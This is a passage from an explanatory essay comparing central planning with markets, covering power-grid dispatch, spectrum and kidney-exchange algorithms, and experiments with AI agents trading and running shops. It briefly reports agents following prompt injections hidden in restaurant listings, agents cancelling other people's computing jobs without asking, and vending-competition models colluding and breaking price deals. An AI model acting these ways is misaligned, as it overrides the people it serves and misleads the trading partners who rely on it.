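3. On the day itself, the software adjusts every station's output every five minutes as demand, wind and sunshine change. Each calculation has to finish in well under a minute.

Suppose Town A's power stations can produce plenty of electricity at $20 per megawatt-hour, while Town B's stations charge $50. The line between the towns carries at most 100 megawatts (MW).

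| | Town A | Town B |
|---|---|---|
| Demand | 50 MW | 150 MW |
| Output | 150 MW | 50 MW |
| Cost of output | $3,000 an hour | $2,500 an hour |
| Price per megawatt-hour | $20 | $50 |

The cheapest plan fills the line with Town A's power and costs $5,500 an hour. If the line had no limit, Town A could supply both towns for $4,000, so the limit costs $1,500 an hour. Another megawatt would cost $20 an hour in Town A but $50 in Town B, because the line is full and Town B would have to use its own stations. These are the shadow prices of electricity in each town. PJM (2020) calls them locational marginal prices and describes them as the main price signal in its energy markets.

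Customers in the two towns pay $8,500 an hour, but the power stations receive only $5,500. The other $3,000 comes from moving 100 MW from where power costs $20 to where it costs $50. Grid operators call this money congestion, and it is twice the actual cost of the line limit. According to the *2025 Annual State of the Market Report for PJM* (2026) by Monitoring Analytics, the grid's independent market monitor, congestion in PJM came to $3.17 billion in 2025. Unlimited lines wouldn't necessarily save that much. The price gap is still useful to anyone considering a larger line, because it shows that each extra megawatt of capacity would save $30 an hour as long as the line stayed full.

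### How big is the problem?

Pan, Holzer and Chen (2020) report in *HIPPO* that MISO's software handled 1,390 generating units and 43,962 points on the network in 2020. It also monitored about 7,000 security constraints, which keep the grid working if a line or power station fails, and processed more than 16,000 bids from traders betting on prices without supplying power. PNNL (2020), a US national laboratory, reported that operators have two to three hours to settle the next day's market, including about 30 minutes to find the cheapest plan.

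*Evaluating a GPU-Enabled Solver for Scalable Unit Commitment in Large Power Grids* (Sharadga, Chehade and Mohammadi, 2026) uses a test grid with 6,717 network points. Planning the grid's operation for eight hours involves 104,868 yes-or-no decisions, such as whether a power station is on or off, along with 2.2 million other quantities and 2 million constraints. This is much smaller than Shalizi's Soviet plan, which has 12 billion quantities, but the yes-or-no decisions make the problem harder to solve.

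Better methods have greatly reduced planning time. When Pan and colleagues planned in 15-minute intervals instead of hourly ones, a standard solver took 17.5 hours on the hardest case, while their method took 21 minutes. In *Fast Relax-and-Round Unit Commitment With Economic Horizons*, Regev, Brody and colleagues (2026) scheduled more than 20,000 generators in about ten seconds on ordinary hardware.

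Most grid operators save time by simplifying the physics of the power network. With the full physics, a leading commercial solver couldn't find any workable plan for a 100-point grid in 15 minutes, according to *Fast Relax-and-Round Unit Commitment with Topological Constraints* (2026). The paper's method planned a 20,000-point grid in about seven minutes, but nobody has yet proved how close its plans come to the best possible one.

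Machine learning has only a supporting role in this work. Chen and colleagues trained a neural network to predict the output of stations on the French grid in milliseconds, with errors below 0.6 percent. They wanted operators to use it to check thousands of possible situations quickly, and to keep using the ordinary optimiser for actual decisions.

The yes-or-no decisions also mean that prices don't always cover costs. If a station in Town B spends $1,000 to start up and then sells power at the $50 it costs to produce, it loses the $1,000. Operators therefore make extra payments, known as uplift, to stations they have told to run. PJM's uplift was $765 million in 2025, about 1 percent of its total billing.

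### Does central dispatch beat private deals?

American regions adopted these systems at different times, which let economists compare them. In *Imperfect Markets versus Imperfect Regulation in US Electricity Generation*, Cicala (2022) found that market dispatch cut production costs by 5 percent. Areas traded 25 percent more electricity with one another, and the cost of running uneconomical stations fell by 16 percent. An NBER summary of an earlier version, *Imperfect Electricity Markets versus Imperfect Regulation* (2017), put the saving at $3 billion a year. But before the change, many utilities had mainly run their own stations for their own customers, so the study partly compares small planners with a large auction.

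The expansion of PJM in 2004 is a better test of central calculation against private trade. Mansur and White (2008), in *Market Organization and Efficiency in Electricity Markets*, found that efficiency improved substantially when a large region switched from private deals to an auction. R Street Institute's *Why wholesale market benefits are not always apparent in customer bills* (2021) reports that nineteen Midwestern utilities already traded with their eastern neighbours, but the energy they traded tripled after they joined. The gains exceeded $160 million a year, against a one-off cost of $40 million. In *The Efficiency and Environmental Impacts of Market Organization*, Brehm and Zhang (2019) estimated that a similar switch in Texas saved about $59 million a year.

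A central computer can do better than companies bargaining in pairs, at least for electricity. Two companies can't easily tell whether their deal will overload a line that a better deal would use, whereas the grid operator sees every offer and every line.

On his blog Streetwise Professor, Craig Pirrong accepts that these systems resemble the market socialism of Lange and Lerner. But he points out that the operator's algorithm works from offers and bids that market participants submit. An owner who knows a boiler is wearing out can ask for more money to run it hard, and the operator doesn't need to know why.

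Owners don't always make honest offers. If one company owned every station in Town B, it could ask for $500 instead of $50, because the town needs at least 50 MW from it at any price. Monitoring Analytics judged PJM's energy prices competitive overall in 2025, but judged the structure of its local markets uncompetitive. PJM therefore tests whether owners could raise prices this way. If they could, PJM can replace their offers with ones based on the station's costs.

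In these cases the operator acts more like a planner who knows the facts. It can do this partly because fuel has a market price. PJM doesn't have to work out what gas is worth, and gas accounted for $22 of its average price of $51 per megawatt-hour in 2025.

Central dispatch has been less successful at getting companies to build power stations. PJM holds separate auctions that pay owners to have capacity available in future years. Utility Dive reports that PJM fell about 210 MW short of its capacity target in the auction for 2026/2027 and about 6,520 MW short in the next one. The market monitor, quoted in MyChesCo's *PJM Market Report Finds Energy Markets Competitive, Capacity Markets Not*, said these auctions weren't competitive, largely because of forecast demand from data centres. The software can calculate which existing stations should run, but investors deciding whether to build new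 ones have to guess how many data centres there will be in ten years.

Mistakes in a central system can also affect everyone at once. Energy Central's *Power producers ask FERC to reverse MISO’s $280M capacity auction ‘adjustment’* describes a coding error in MISO's 2025-26 capacity auction. MISO later corrected the payments, which in effect cut the price by 56 percent in its southern region and 31 percent in the north. Power producers objected that investors can't rely on an auction if the operator can change the result months later.

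### Television channels and kidneys

In 2016 and 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) bought airwaves from television stations and sold them to mobile phone companies and other buyers. It offered each station a high price to give up its channel, then lowered the offer round by round. A station could refuse at any point and keep broadcasting, perhaps on a different channel. Before each cut, software checked whether the station could still fit into the remaining channels without interfering with others. If it couldn't, the FCC stopped lowering the price and bought the channel.

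The FCC first tried to clear 126 megahertz of spectrum. The stations wanted $86.4 billion for it, but the buyers offered only about $23 billion. The rules required the buyers to cover the cost, so the FCC tried again with smaller amounts of spectrum. On the fourth attempt, 175 stations accepted a total of $10.05 billion, and the buyers paid $19.8 billion. The auction cleared 84 megahertz, and nearly 1,000 other stations had to change channels. Engineers could have worked out how to clear 126 megahertz, but the FCC needed the bids to learn that it wasn't worth doing.

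Kidney exchange works without prices, since nearly every country bans the sale of organs. Suppose Alice wants to give a kidney to her husband Bob, and Carlos wants to give one to his sister Dana, but neither kidney is a match. If Alice's kidney matches Dana and Carlos's matches Bob, the donors can swap. Software searches a pool of such pairs for the combination that allows the most transplants, usually giving extra weight to patients who are hard to match.

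Most swaps involve only two or three pairs. Nobody can legally force Carlos to donate once Dana has her kidney, so surgeons usually perform all the operations at the same time, which is hard to arrange for larger groups. A donor with no particular patient in mind can start a much longer chain, because each patient can then receive a kidney before their own donor gives one.

American hospitals perform roughly 1,000 exchange transplants a year, out of more than 25,000 kidney transplants. Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues estimated in *Market Failure in Kidney Exchange* (2019) that fixing the system's problems would increase exchange transplants by 30 to 63 percent. Hospitals arrange most swaps among their own patients instead of entering them in a national pool. When a hospital swaps kidneys between two easily matched patient-donor pairs, two patients get transplants. Swapping each of those pairs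 with a harder-to-match pair elsewhere might have helped four patients, but the first hospital would have faced extra work and delay without treating any more of its own patients. A better algorithm won't help if participants don't give it the data, even when they all share the goal of saving lives.

### Why is there planning inside markets?

In his 1991 Nobel lecture, Coase said that firms had puzzled him since he was a student. Lenin had wanted to run the Russian economy as one big factory, which many Western economists thought was impossible. Yet the West had some very large factories, whose managers gave orders instead of holding auctions.

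His answer, transaction costs, also explains why one firm doesn't take over everything. Suppose Walmart could make a T-shirt in its own factory for $4.00, plus 50 cents to manage the work. If an outside factory charges $4.20 and the deal costs 10 cents to arrange, Walmart should buy the shirt. Coase expected firms to keep growing until the last task cost as much to organise inside as to buy from someone else. Firms eventually reach that point because managers of a bigger firm have more to keep track of and make more mistakes.

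Leigh Phillips and Michal Rozworski argue in *The People's Republic of Walmart* (2019) that Walmart and Amazon already plan on the scale of national economies, so planning clearly works, and the remaining question is who should control it. They contrast Walmart with the retailer Sears, whose chairman split it into divisions that competed with one another for money and advertising space. Sears filed for bankruptcy in 2018. It had been losing customers for years before the split, but its experience suggests that a market inside a firm can be worse than a plan.

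The comparison with countries exaggerates how much these firms plan. Walmart's sales of $713 billion include what it pays suppliers for goods, whereas a country's GDP counts only the value added there. Walmart keeps about a quarter of its sales after paying for the goods, so it adds at most about $180 billion in value, less than Hungary's GDP. Amazon plans its warehouses and deliveries in detail, but independent sellers account for about 60 percent of the items sold on its site and make many of their own decisions about stock and prices.

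These firms also depend on outside prices, such as the $4.20 that Walmart compares with its own costs. But Walmart's data on sales, stock and delivery times would be useful under any system, so The Daily Economy's *The Knowledge Socialists (Still) Can’t Calculate* goes too far when it claims that the data that planners need don't exist at all without markets.

Firms can also fail, which puts an end to their mistakes. The American retailer Target opened 133 stores in Canada starting in 2013 and closed them all in 2015. Staff had entered so much wrong information about products, such as their size and weight, that shelves stood empty while warehouses overflowed. Shoppers went to other stores, but if Target had been the country's only retailer, they would have faced shortages until it corrected its data.

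Pirrong adds that employees know a lot that their employers don't, and that firms design accounting systems and pay schemes partly to get at that knowledge. He asks why this would be easy for an AI running something much larger than a firm.

### Has technology moved decisions to head office?

The cookie chain Mrs. Fields automated much of its store management in the 1980s. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig describe how its software forecast the number of customers, then instructed each store when to mix dough, which cookies to bake, whether to call in more staff and when to hand out free samples. "The manager's responsibility is to execute the plan," co-founder Debbi Fields said. The system worked, but it couldn't protect the company from a bad expansion, and lenders took over most of it in 1993.

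From 1987, Walmart linked its stores to headquarters by satellite so managers there could see sales of each product as they happened. In 1991 it introduced Retail Link, which generated orders for each store automatically and shared sales data with suppliers. Managers at headquarters chose what each store would stock.

Small retailers lost market share over the same period. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite figures showing that American retailers with fewer than 100 employees took more than half of retail spending in 1982 and about a quarter in 2017. Firms with a single shop accounted for about half of retail sales in 1977 and a third in 2007. Technology probably contributed, since firms that invest heavily in it tend to grow larger, more in sales than in staff. But chains also gained from cheap imports and bulk buying, so the figures don't show how much of the change came from better planning.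 National concentration can also rise while local shoppers gain more choice, as when a national chain opens in a town that had only one shop.

The evidence on AI itself is limited. *Artificial Intelligence, Firm Growth, and Product Innovation* (2024), by Tania Babina and colleagues, found that American firms that invested more in AI during the 2010s grew faster, especially if they were already large. Neither that paper nor Kim and Koning's study of AI-native start-ups measured how much firms did for themselves instead of buying from others, which is what Coase's theory is about.

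### What do the working systems have in common?

All of these systems have a goal that the people running them accept, and most of the relevant facts are measurable:

| | Goal | What it measures | What it leaves to others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power grid | Meet demand at the lowest cost | Output, demand and line limits | The price of gas and which stations to build |
| Spectrum auction | Clear as much spectrum as buyers will pay for | Interference between stations | What buyers do with the airwaves |
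| Kidney exchange | As many transplants as possible, with some priorities | Blood and tissue types | How many surgeons to train |
| Walmart | Profit | Sales, stock and deliveries | What suppliers charge and what customers buy |

These systems also need ways to make people follow the plan. The FCC controlled broadcasting licences, and Walmart can dismiss a manager who ignores head office. PJM's powers are weaker in practice. Since 2018 its monitor has urged it to stop paying uplift to power stations that don't follow instructions, but PJM has not adopted the recommendation. Kidney exchanges have almost no power over donors, so surgeons operate simultaneously to prevent a donor from backing out after their intended recipient has received a kidney.

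Kidney exchange shows that an algorithm can sometimes allocate resources without prices. Each patient needs one kidney, and doctors can test whether a particular kidney is likely to work, so the software never has to compare kidneys with anything else. The hospital does have to make such comparisons when it decides whether to spend money on another operating theatre or more nurses, and it makes them using wages and prices from the rest of the economy.

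An AI could bring more industries into systems like these, but each addition would remove some of the outside prices the systems use. Today PJM can look up the price of gas. If it also ran the gas fields, fertiliser factories and home heating, it would have to work out for itself how much gas was worth in each use.

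## How well do AI agents trade and run businesses?

If AI agents traded for separate owners, there would still be market prices, which would disappear if one planner ran every industry. Each agent would act on what its owner knows and wants, so nobody would have to collect that information in one place. Researchers can already test this alternative to planning on a small scale.

### Cheaper deals

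*The Coasean Singularity?* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI agents could greatly reduce transaction costs, because most of these costs come from office work that agents can do cheaply. In the shirt market described earlier, a transaction cost of $2 per sale meant that only two sales were worthwhile, for a net gain of $9. If agents arranged each sale for 10 cents, the third sale would also go ahead and the net gain would rise to $13.70.

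Agents also have less reason to hurry. People often settle for a mediocre deal because their time is valuable, but an agent could start looking for a summer rental a year and a half early and negotiate with many landlords at once.

AI agents might also make some good market rules practical. In 1962 David Gale and Lloyd Shapley described a way to match people with jobs. Everyone applies to their favourite employer, and each employer provisionally keeps its best applicants and rejects the rest. Rejected applicants apply to their next choice, and this repeats until the applications stop. No worker and employer would then both prefer each other to the match they got, and workers can't gain by misstating their preferences. Few labour markets work this way, partly because people would have to rank a huge number of jobs, but an agent that knew its owner's tastes could do the ranking.

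This doesn't mean that markets will replace firms, because AI could also lower the cost of managing work inside them. In the earlier example based on Coase's theory, Walmart could make a shirt for $4.50, including 50 cents for management, or buy one for $4.30, including the cost of arranging the deal. If AI cut the management cost to 10 cents, Walmart should make the shirt itself for $4.10, even if arranging deals with outside factories cost nothing.

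Shahidi and colleagues also expect new problems. If agents can write job applications for almost nothing, employers will receive too many to read, and may have to charge for applications or limit them some other way. Firms may also make their prices harder to compare. The internet mostly didn't eliminate price differences between sellers, although many economists expected it to.

*Virtual Agent Economies*, a Google DeepMind paper by Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), describes how AI personal assistants might trade. If two people's agents want the same beach house for the same week, the agent whose owner cares less about the beach could give way in return for a payment, then spend it on something its owner cares about more. Agents might use a special currency for this, with limits on exchanging it for ordinary money, so that a crash among agents would do less damage elsewhere. A completely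 sealed market would be useless, though, because nobody would get the house. Tomašev and colleagues expect that, unless people design an alternative, agents will trade throughout the ordinary economy, where an event like the flash crash could spread.

### Does a better agent get a better price?

In December 2025, 69 Anthropic employees let AI agents buy and sell belongings for them (Anthropic, *Project Deal*, 2026). Claude first interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to trade and at what price. Anthropic gave each agent $100 to spend. The agents posted listings, haggled in ordinary English and closed deals on the messaging service Slack without consulting the employees.

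The agents made 186 deals, worth just over $4,000 in total, from more than 500 listed items. The employees then met and exchanged the goods, and one received the same model of snowboard he already owned.

Anthropic had secretly run four versions of the market at once, with the same people and goods. In two of them, including the one that counted, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's frontier model. In the other two, each person was equally likely to get Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, a weaker model. For the same item, an Opus agent earned $2.68 more than a Haiku agent when selling and paid $2.45 less when buying. Each difference is roughly an eighth of the average price, $20.05. A broken folding bike sold for $65 when Opus was selling and $38 when Haiku was selling to the same buyer. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no clear difference.

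The owners barely noticed the difference between the models. On a scale from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other), where 4 is fair, they rated Opus agents' deals 4.05 on average and Haiku agents' deals 4.06. These averages could hide some unfairness, since deals bad for buyers might cancel out deals bad for sellers. But only 17 of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other preferred their Opus results, a split that could easily be chance.

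Because the goods and their owners were real, this is good evidence that stronger agents can win money from weaker ones without anyone noticing. It is weaker evidence that agents make trade more efficient, because there was no comparison group of employees who haggled for themselves. The traders were also colleagues who had volunteered, so few had much reason to cheat. Anthropic tested only these two models, which are now well behind the best, but newer models won't remove the stronger agents' advantage if some people can afford better ones than others.

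Better information can matter even more. Qian (2026), in *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents*, had three copies of Claude Opus 4.8 bet against one another for 40 rounds. Each received a clue about the same part of a hidden outcome. One agent's clue was always right, another's was right 90 percent of the time, and the third's 75 percent. In each round, the agents spread their money across the possible outcomes, and those who had bet on the right one shared the pot in proportion to their bets. Theory predicts that

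growth of A's wealth − growth of B's wealth = A's information − B's information

Information here measures how much a clue narrows the possibilities. The perfect clue scores 0.693 and the 90 percent clue 0.368. The agent with the perfect clue should therefore pull ahead of its nearest rival by about 38 percent a round and be more than 400,000 times as rich after 40 rounds. In at least four of the five runs, that agent ended with almost all the money.

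Qian published the predictions before running the experiment, which makes the result more credible. But every gain in this game was somebody else's loss. In ordinary trade both sides can gain, as when a tailor sells a customer a shirt, so wealth should concentrate much more slowly.

### Three hundred restaurants

Before agents can bargain, they have to find someone to trade with. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, simulated a market in which AI agents ordered food for 100 imaginary customers from 300 Mexican restaurants, each with its own AI agent. A customer might want a plate of crispy flautas at a restaurant with outdoor seating. The customer's gain was

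gain = value of the meal × fit − price

Fit was 1 if the order met all of the customer's requirements and 0 if it missed any. A customer who wanted outdoor seating and paid $11 for the right food at a restaurant without it therefore lost the full $11.

GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the best possible result when a perfect search engine gave them the three best matches. The commercial models did worse when agents had to write their own searches, but they still beat a shopper who always chose the cheapest restaurant with the right menu.

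When a search returned 100 restaurants instead of three, customers' total gains fell by 4 percent with GPT-4o, 44 percent with GPT-5 and 65 percent with Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 was using minimal reasoning, so it could probably have done better. Shahidi and colleagues expect easier search to be one of the main benefits of agents, but most of these agents contacted only a few restaurants, however many they could see.

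The agents also tended to accept the first offer they received. Depending on the model and market, they chose it 60 to 100 percent of the time and rarely chose the third. Bansal and colleagues estimate that this gave the fastest sellers a 10- to 30-fold advantage, although it was only 4.5-fold for GPT-4.1 when hiring contractors. Taking the first good offer is sensible when offers are similar, but if most agents do it, a restaurant gains more by replying a second sooner than by charging a dollar less. A marketplace might prevent this by collecting the offers and delivering them all at once.

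In another test, some restaurants hid fake instructions in their descriptions, telling agents to choose them. GPT-4o often sent these restaurants all of its payments, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never followed the instructions. But Sonnet 4.5 took the first offer every time in some tests, so a model that resists fraud may still fail to compare offers. The study dates from October 2025 and includes no newer models.

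### Vernon Smith's market with AI traders

In 1962 the American economist Vernon Smith published experiments showing how little traders need to know to find an equilibrium price. Each buyer was secretly told the most they could pay, and each seller the least they could accept. Buyers then called out bids and sellers called out asking prices, a format known as a double auction. Within a few rounds, they were trading close to the price at which supply equalled demand, though nobody had told them what it was.

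Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026), in *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, repeated one of these experiments with AI agents. The market had 11 buyers and 11 sellers, with limits from $0.75 to $3.25. Supply equals demand at $2, with six trades a round. The sixth trade adds nothing, because the buyer and seller both have a limit of $2, so five well-chosen trades would capture all the possible gains. By the fifth and last round, the results were:

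| Traders | Trades | Average price | Typical distance from $2 | Share of possible gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (1962) | 6 | $2.03 | 3.5% | – |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 6.2 | $2.13 | 11.7% | 91% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.1 | $2.24 | 28.1% | 72% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.5 | $1.82 | 15.6% | 67% |

GPT-5.4 did worst because its agents usually improved an offer by only one cent and then waited for the gap between bids and asking prices to close. Closing a 50-cent gap this way takes 50 improvements, and the 22 traders shared only 300 turns a round. GPT-5.4 mini, a smaller model, did better partly because its buyers often raised their bids by more than 25 cents at a time.

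Longer rounds would probably have produced more trades. Smith's figures also come from a single session, while the AI figures are averages of ten. Struski and colleagues caution that they didn't design the study to test whether larger models trade worse. In 1993, Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder found that programs bidding at random, but never at a loss, captured nearly all the possible gains in a double auction. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) explains that the market's structure made up for the traders' lack of rationality. So the GPT-5.4 agents could have improved the market without more intelligence, by accepting smaller profits sooner.

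### Sharing without prices

Many things that people share have no price, such as a clinic's calendar. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, compared one agent that served a whole group with teams in which every person had a separate agent. They tested five models across 77 scenarios in four settings. The models included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, both much newer than those in Project Deal. Claude Opus 5 scored as follows in three of the settings:

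| | One shared agent | Separate agents that could exchange messages |
|---|---|---|
| Dividing a computing budget (share of best possible value) | 64% | 30% |
| Choosing which software fixes to release before a deadline (share of best possible value) | 92% | 81% |
| Booking urgent patients at a full clinic (success rate) | 84% | 71% |

In the fourth setting, groups ordered food or booked trips together, and one person in each group made a special request. The shared agent met that request about twice as often.

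Groups of 4 to 16 researchers shared a computing budget that was too small to cover everything they wanted. In larger teams, a smaller share of agents took any action. With Claude Sonnet 5, 66 percent of agents acted in teams of four, but only 10 percent did in teams of sixteen. GPT and Qwen agents, by contrast, often cancelled or shrank other people's computing jobs without asking. Runs in which this happened usually produced more value, though the people whose jobs were cancelled might have objected.

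Simple rules removed much of the gap. In the group orders, an agent often paid before reading the others' messages. When software blocked payment until the agent had read them, Opus 5 met the special request in 73 percent of the cases it had previously failed, compared with 46 percent when it tried again without the block. At the clinic, firmer instructions about booking urgent patients raised the Opus 5 teams' success rate to 95 percent, higher than the shared agent's rate without those instructions.

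Paliskara and colleagues compared a well-informed planner with groups that had neither a planner nor a market, so their results support planning less than they seem to. The separate agents had no prices to guide them. If each researcher's agent had received money to bid for computing time, those with urgent jobs could have outbid the rest. People also told the shared agent directly what they needed, and nobody exaggerated to get a bigger share. Hayek and Hurwicz thought planners would lack this advantage.

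Separate agents can also make choices that are too similar. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents had to divide themselves between two resources. A group completed the maximum of eight jobs only if at least six agents chose the first resource and at least two chose the second. In one test, each agent received its own random number. Agents chose the first resource about as often overall, but choices within each group became more mixed, and nine of the 24 groups completed all eight jobs.

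Qian found something similar when 20 copies of Claude Opus 4.8 chose among 16 positions. One set of rewards favoured position 12, while a bonus favoured position 0. When the bonus exceeded the largest rival reward, all 20 agents settled on position 0. When the two were close, the whole group could settle on either position by chance. If real markets behaved this way, a government that raised a tax gradually might see no effect for years and then a sudden switch. But these agents all faced the same rewards and earned extra for staying near their neighbours, so it isn't surprising that they moved together. Real firms have different costs and would probably switch at different times.

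### Can an AI run a shop?

Early in 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, put Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, with a fridge, some baskets and a tablet for payments. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that the AI, nicknamed Claudius, found suppliers quickly but lost money over about a month. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, Claudius said only that it would keep the request in mind. It sold tungsten cubes for less than it had paid for them, and for a time it told customers to send money to an account that didn't exist.

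Claudius performed better after Anthropic switched it to Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. According to Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (2025), loss-making weeks largely disappeared, and the business expanded to New York and London. Anthropic also gave Claudius better tools, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the models. One of the most useful changes was making Claudius check costs and delivery times before quoting a price.

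Adding an AI chief executive helped less. It cut discounts by about 80 percent but tripled the number of refunds, and it approved Claudius's requests to be lenient with customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Both AIs used the same model and had many of the same blind spots. Neither saw a problem with a contract to buy onions at a price fixed in advance until an employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. A company run by copies of one model would need another way to catch such mistakes.

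Wall Street Journal reporters tested the system in their newsroom and were more difficult customers than Anthropic's staff. Futurism reports that the system started with $1,000, ordered a PlayStation 5, wine and a live fish, and went broke.

Andon Labs also runs a simulation called Vending-Bench. In the second version, a model manages a vending machine for a simulated year and deals with dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and demands for refunds. The model's score is the money it has at the end, averaged over five runs. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000, far more than the leading models had made.

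The latest published test had newer models compete with each other. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 finished with an average of $11,182, ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. Claude's result isn't directly comparable with the human estimate, because rivals on the same street take customers and push down prices. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to the others and soon undercut it.

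Real shops have been harder to run. Andon Labs had installed seven AI-run vending machines by August 2025, all in the offices of AI companies or similar firms (Andon Labs, *Safety Report August 2025*, 2025). In April 2026 it opened Andon Market, a San Francisco shop with an AI manager called Luna, which runs on Claude models. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, after someone reminded it of a policy it had written and forgotten. *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026) adds that people reviewed the decision and carried it out.

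In September, Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) relayed a local news report that the shop had no customers and was losing money fast. Schäfer's *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco* also reports losses, but says the staff were satisfied. It is hard to know how much Luna is to blame for the losses, because many new shops lose money and Andon Labs may not mind if this one does. In *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, Barmann (2026) sees no clear purpose for the shop except as marketing for Andon Labs.

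### From a shop to an economy

These experiments leave out some of an economy's hardest decisions. The agents in Project Deal traded existing snowboards, and each trader in the double auction knew exactly what a unit was worth to it. No agent had to decide whether to build a snowboard factory, which might take years to pay for itself and would use steel and labour that other people want. So the results don't show whether prices set by AI traders would guide investment well, which was Mises's main concern.

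Like Walmart, the AI-run shops rely on outside prices, wages and rents, which people still largely set. If AI managed most shops, suppliers and rental properties, those figures would depend on AI decisions too, and a mistake shared by many agents could affect all of them.

In Magentic Marketplace, neither buyers nor sellers could learn from experience. Real restaurants would soon discover that agents favour fast replies and would change how they do business. New firms would open to exploit the agents' other habits, and the agents' developers would try to correct those habits. Researchers cannot learn the outcome of these changes from a test that lasts for one order.

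The strongest models of December 2026 are also newer than any in these studies. They might compare more offers or close deals faster, but GPT-5.4 did poorly against a smaller model in the same family, so more capable traders may not always improve a market.

Larger simulations include thousands of artificial households and firms. But *From Economic Agents to Agentic Economies* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) surveyed this work and found few systems that researchers keep in line with real data or whose economic mechanisms they have validated. Another obstacle is the amount of computing that simulations built on leading models need. Running 74 of the *Worse Together* scenarios once each with teams of Opus 5 agents takes about 3.4 billion tokens, the small chunks of text that models process, and none of those teams had more than 52 agents.

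Researchers could compare markets and planning more fairly without using many more agents. They could give the 16 users of a shared computing budget some money and let their agents bid for computing time, while a single agent divided an equal budget among another 16 users. They could reward users for getting their own jobs done, so that users with a planner had a reason to exaggerate how urgent their jobs were.

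## How much could automation raise output?

AI could do the work of an economy as well as coordinate it. Economists' estimates of how much automating the work would add to output range from less than 1 percent in a decade to growth fast enough to double the economy every few years. Most of these estimates start from the same simple model.

### Which tasks do machines take over?

In the task model, production consists of many tasks, and firms use machines for the tasks that machines do more cheaply than people. Suppose a worker costs $5 an hour and sews 4 shirts in that time, while a robot costs $30 an hour and sews 20. Sewing a shirt costs $1.25 with the worker and $1.50 with the robot, so the factory keeps its workers. It will switch once the robot can sew more than 24 shirts an hour or wages rise above $6 an hour.

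When a task such as sewing switches from people to machines, the two cost the same, so the switch itself saves nothing. The gain comes later, because machines improve faster than people. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) estimates that machines' productivity at a given task has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people's. At that rate, the cost of robot sewing falls by a quarter relative to human sewing over ten years.

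Jones and Tonetti also calculate that if American businesses had automated no more tasks after 1950, they would have lost 87 percent of the growth in total factor productivity (output per unit of all inputs combined) by 2023. This figure is rough because it relies on ChatGPT's answers about which tasks firms had automated and when.

### From cheaper tasks to a richer economy

In 1978 the economist Charles Hulten proved a theorem that turns savings on particular tasks into an estimate for the whole economy. In an efficient economy, and for small improvements,

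gain in total factor productivity ≈ tasks' share of the economy × average cost saving

If bookkeeping takes up $5 of every $100 in the economy and becomes 20 percent cheaper, that saves $1, enough to raise output by about 1 percent.

Daron Acemoglu applied this to AI in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He took an estimate that AI could help with 19.9 percent of tasks, measured by value, and assumed that firms would find it profitable to use AI for 23 percent of those within ten years, or 4.6 percent of all tasks. In early experiments, AI had cut labour costs by an average of 27 percent. Labour makes up a little over half of total costs, so the saving on the total cost of those tasks was 14.4 percent.

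4.6% × 14.4% ≈ 0.66% over ten years

Acemoglu's arithmetic is sound, but his inputs reflect the AI of 2023. The experiments mostly tested people using early chatbots for jobs such as writing and customer service. The 23 percent came from research on computer vision, not language models. AI agents can now finish many tasks without a person guiding each step, so both the savings and the 23 percent may be much too low. If firms automated all 19.9 percent of the tasks and saved twice as much on each, the same formula would give 5.7 percent. Acemoglu also left out any effect of AI on scientific research.

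*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) updates the calculation using experiments on consulting, data analysis and management tasks. It multiplies 19.9 percent of tasks by a projected productivity gain of 175.1 percent and by labour's 57 percent share of costs, which gives about 20 percent over a decade. That is probably too high, because someone who produces 2.75 times as much per hour cuts the labour cost of each unit by 64 percent, not 175 percent. Using 64 percent gives about 7 percent. If firms again found only 23 percent of these tasks worth automating, the estimate would fall to 1.7 percent.

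Other estimates fall in between. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of Acemoglu's inputs and got a gain of 0.7 percentage points a year, about ten times his. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) cites an OECD estimate that AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 points a year to labour productivity growth in the countries most exposed to it. It also cites a much lower estimate from the Penn Wharton Budget Model, in which AI raises American output by 1.5 percent by 2035.

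In November 2025 Anthropic estimated that AI could add 1.8 percentage points a year to American labour productivity growth, roughly doubling its recent rate. The company relied on Claude's own estimates of how much time it saved, and didn't count the time people spent on a task outside the chat. Anthropic later roughly halved the estimate to allow for failures, The Decoder reports. When businesses sent tasks to Claude through its programming interface, it succeeded at about 60 percent of those that would take a person less than an hour and 45 percent of those that would take more than five hours.

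### Why the slowest tasks matter most

Hulten's theorem is a poor guide to very large improvements, because their effect depends on how tasks fit together. Suppose a company's output of shirts is the harmonic mean of the design work and the sewing it does:

output = 2 ÷ (1/design + 1/sewing)

If AI improves design but not sewing, output rises like this:

| Design | Sewing | Output |
|---|---|---|
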